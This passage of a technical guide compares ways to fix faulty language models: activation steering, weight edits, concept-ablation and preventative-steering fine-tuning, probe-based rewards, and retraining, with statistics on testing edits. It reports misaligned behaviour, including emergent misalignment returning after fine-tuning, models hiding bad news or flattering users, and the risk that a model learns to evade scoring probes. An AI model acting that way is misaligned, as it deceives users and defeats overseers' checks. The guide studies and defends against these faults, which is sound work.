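Automatic rules can catch much of the broken output. *Look Before You Steer* flags an output if it has fewer than five tokens, if it repeats a token more than 15 times in a row, or if the unedited model assigns it a very low probability. These rules flagged about 24% of outputs at one layer, and those outputs were excluded from the study's scores. Excluding them is reasonable for studying how features work, but a developer should count them as failures because users would receive them.

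The comparison with a random feature in step 3 matters for a similar reason. When He and colleagues steered a model with a random feature, it almost stopped refusing requests, whether harmful or harmless. The steering had disrupted the model, but a developer whose model refused too many harmless requests could have mistaken the result for a successful repair.

### Testing beyond the original prompts

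For a model that hides bad news from customers, the reworded cases would include other ways of asking about a late order. The indirect cases could include asking the model to summarize the customer's file for a colleague or draft the email about the new delivery date. These tests are easy to skip, but they often show whether an edit worked, as they did for the weight edits that failed on negations or reworded prompts.

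The related cases in step 5 should resemble the behaviour being edited but be ones where the model's behaviour should stay the same. For example, a model edited to stop flattering users should still praise good work. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) compares steering methods with and without "control" examples, which show behaviour that the edit should preserve. Using such examples to calculate the direction is sensible, but step 5 then needs different ones, because the direction may already fit the first set.

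Suppose that the edited model answers 1,000 independent, unrelated prompts and none of the answers goes wrong. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of a result this clean is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

If an edited model handles 1,000 test prompts without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million requests. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so ruling out more than one failure in 100,000 would take about 300,000 prompts without a failure. A single failure among the 1,000 prompts would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

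Independence is hard to achieve. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) test for misalignment with 480 answers, but these are ten answers to each of 48 questions, and they acknowledge that their confidence intervals ignore this. If the ten answers to a question always passed or failed together, 480 clean answers would provide no more evidence than 48, and the upper limit would be 6% instead of 0.6%. A thousand variations on 20 templates have the same weakness. The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt tested, so prompts in English reveal little about failures in Turkish.

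### Further training and other edits

Companies usually keep training a model after editing it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) shows why step 7 is necessary. Its method stops a model from strengthening a fixed set of features during fine-tuning, and it reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six subject areas. The misalignment returned with prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers. A developer should therefore train a copy of the edited model for at least as long as the next planned update will take, and measure the fault at regular intervals.

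For an activation edit, step 7 tests whether the old direction still works on the new weights. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) calculated a direction for honesty in Llama 3.3 70B, then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned and less honest. Steering the new model with the old direction still raised its honesty score from 46% to between 75% and 79%, depending on the method.

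Step 8 is a test for edits that are harmless alone but not together. If each of two edits lowers a benchmark score by 1 point and both together lower it by 6, the interaction accounts for the other 4 points. Lei and colleagues had this kind of problem when they combined two mathematics edits and the model's algebra got much worse. Ten edits form 45 pairs, so it makes sense to test the whole set first and examine pairs only if the result is worse than expected from the separate tests.

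### How edits compare with prompting and fine-tuning

These tests take a lot of work, so a developer should first consider whether a simpler method would do better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the main options on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. It used two layers of each model and 500 concepts per layer, taken from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features. For each concept, the methods that learn from examples received up to 144 texts, half with the concept and half without.

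In the detection task, a method has to pick out passages that contain the concept. Some of the other passages use a related word in the wrong sense, such as "bank" in a passage about a river when the concept is finance. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

In the steering task, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$), and the total is the harmonic mean:

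$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give a combined score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the combined score zero. The team tried 14 strengths for each steering method, chose the strength that did best on five instructions, and tested it on five others. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
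| Fine-tuned change to activations (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Main direction of difference between random pairs of texts | 0.712 | 0.127 |
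| Main direction of variation among texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained only to produce the concept | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Prompting scored highest on the steering task, followed by the three kinds of fine-tuning and then ReFT-r1. Every other direction scored far lower. Prompting and LoReFT scored about the same in the smaller model, but prompting scored well above everything else in the larger one, presumably because the larger model follows instructions better. For every steering method, stronger steering made the model worse at following the instruction.

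A direction's success at detecting a concept was poor evidence that it could steer the model. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. SAE features chosen using the training texts were much better detectors than those chosen by label, but slightly worse at steering.

*AxBench* is a harsh test for SAEs in some respects. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to Neuronpedia's labels, which often describe single words rather than broader ideas. The task also suits prompting, because it asks a model to add a topic to its answers. A developer with a faulty model usually wants to remove something the model does despite its instructions, and *AxBench* doesn't test that.

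Later work has narrowed the gap, starting with Arad and colleagues, who selected features by their output. In May 2026, *Steering LLMs?* went further by replacing the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post by subject. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags, kept up to 50 of the best feature-tag pairs per forum, and chose a separate strength for each feature. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*.

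The LoRA and SAE scores aren't quite comparable, because the LoRA score comes from *AxBench*'s 500 concepts, while the SAE scores come from simpler subjects that had already matched a feature well. Prompting also scored higher on the simpler subjects, so LoRA might have too. Prompting still scored higher than the SAE features. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in production, and they see more promise in using it to check what a feature means.

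### Using features to guide training

A developer can combine features with training. Some methods use features during fine-tuning to control what a model learns, and the finished model then runs without any edit.

One of them is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. The developer finds directions $v_j$ for an unwanted concept and removes them from the activations throughout training. If the directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the activations become

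$$h' = h - \sum_j (v_j \cdot h)\, v_j$$

The model then has to fit the training examples without using the concept, so training is less likely to strengthen it. After training, the developer stops removing the directions.

Preventative steering instead adds the unwanted trait during training, using a persona vector, which is a direction for a character trait such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that an automatic process can extract such a vector from a plain-language description of the trait. Suppose the training answers are somewhat sycophantic, and a model would need a sycophancy reading of 5 to produce them. If the model's own reading is 0, ordinary training would push it towards 5. If the developer adds 5 along the persona vector, the model can already produce such answers, so training has little left to change in that direction.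 When the developer removes the vector afterwards, the reading drops back to about 0.

Riché and colleagues compared both methods in nine experiments, each with one trait that the model should learn and one that it shouldn't. In one, they trained the model on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and wanted it to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average, preventative steering gave one of the best trade-offs among the existing methods, and CAFT did less well. The researchers' own method, which temporarily attaches a small set of weights that already produce the bad trait, did better still. But they used their own implementations of the other methods, and the confidence intervals are too wide for a firm ranking.

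Such protection can be temporary. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes a defence by Soligo and colleagues that suppresses misalignment during training but fails after minimal further training without the defence. This and the results from *BLOCK-EM* suggest that a model can often regain a trait if the data keep rewarding it, as in Goodfire's pirate example.

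Stopping fine-tuning earlier may be enough to avoid misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved copies of several models while fine-tuning them on insecure code, and looked for the last copy that wasn't significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. Across seven training runs that ended in misalignment, these copies had learned 93% of the task on average (range 75% to 100%). They could still be slightly more misaligned, for the same reason that 1,000 clean prompts don't rule out a small increase. Still, early stopping needs no features, so it is the baseline that CAFT and preventative steering have to beat.

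### Features as rewards

Goodfire uses features to score a model's attempts during training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) wanted Gemma 3 12B to invent fewer facts. Having Gemini 2.5 Pro check every claim with a web search is expensive, so they used a limited number of these checks to train probes on Gemma's activations, then used the probes to score its attempts. The "features" in the title are readings from these probes, not entries in a catalogue.

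Some of the probes find factual claims in Gemma's answer and estimate whether they are made up. When a claim looks doubtful, Gemma has to keep it, withdraw it or correct it, and another probe scores the result. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The team estimates that using Gemini for the scoring would have cost about $344,000.

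To keep Gemma from learning to evade the probes, Prasad and colleagues ran the scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read text from the model being trained, so that model couldn't raise its score just by changing how its own activations represent a false claim. After training, the probes chose between corrections about as well as before, even when run on the trained model's activations. The researchers concede that longer training might change this.

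The full system reduced invented claims by 58%, but only 10 points of this came from the trained model writing better first drafts. Corrections contributed another 13 points. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections while Gemma was still writing, which led to fewer invented claims in the rest of the answer. The new weights without the probes would give only the 10% reduction, so most of the benefit depends on software that must run alongside the model. Even the full system leaves many errors, since the probes caught 56% of the invented claims and Gemma mishandled 42% of those.

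The team's checks for side effects illustrate steps 5 and 6. A model can invent fewer facts by saying less, but the new model made almost as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6). In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the new model's answer 50.9% of the time. The paper describes the benchmark scores as similar, although the MMLU score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions, so if the team used all of them, the two-point drop is probably not due to chance.

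### Choosing a remedy

The easiest fix to try is an instruction in the prompt. If that fails, the choice between editing the model and retraining it depends mostly on how well the developer understands the fault and how much harm a missed case would do.

For broad faults, the evidence favours retraining. OpenAI's short retraining almost eliminated the misalignment in its copy of GPT-4o. In the Llama 3.3 70B experiment above, steering towards honesty only lowered the misalignment rate from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. The models and tests differ, but the gap between the results is very large. Weight edits are better suited to narrow faults, provided the developer has confirmed the cause, as the particle physicists did before they repaired their jet classifier.

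Passing the tests isn't enough for high-stakes uses. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reproduced Anthropic's basic steering results, then looked for failures. It argues that in safety-critical settings even a few easily found shortcomings are cause for concern. A separate filter on the model's outputs helps because it doesn't depend on the edit. A test of 1,000 prompts with no failures still allows for 3,000 failures per million, and a filter that caught 90% of those would leave 300. The filter will catch fewer if the failures that get past the edit are also hard for it to recognize.

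| Situation | Remedy | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent fix | Activation edit if a tested direction is available, otherwise an outside filter | Either takes effect without a training run, and the developer can switch it off if it misfires. Retraining can follow. |
| One narrow cause | Weight edit | It stays in the model file and leaves most weights alone. It needs evidence of the cause, and tests on negations and rewordings. |
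| Broad behaviour | Retraining, with early stopping or preventative steering if the data also teach something unwanted | One direction rarely covers the whole behaviour, and a short training run can be cheap and far more effective. |
| Closed model | Outside filter, or retraining if the provider offers it | Outsiders can't reach the activations or weights, so they can't make either kind of edit. Only the provider can. |
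| High-stakes use | Retraining and an outside filter together | An edit that passes 1,000 prompts may still fail thousands of times in a million, and a filter can catch some of what training misses. |
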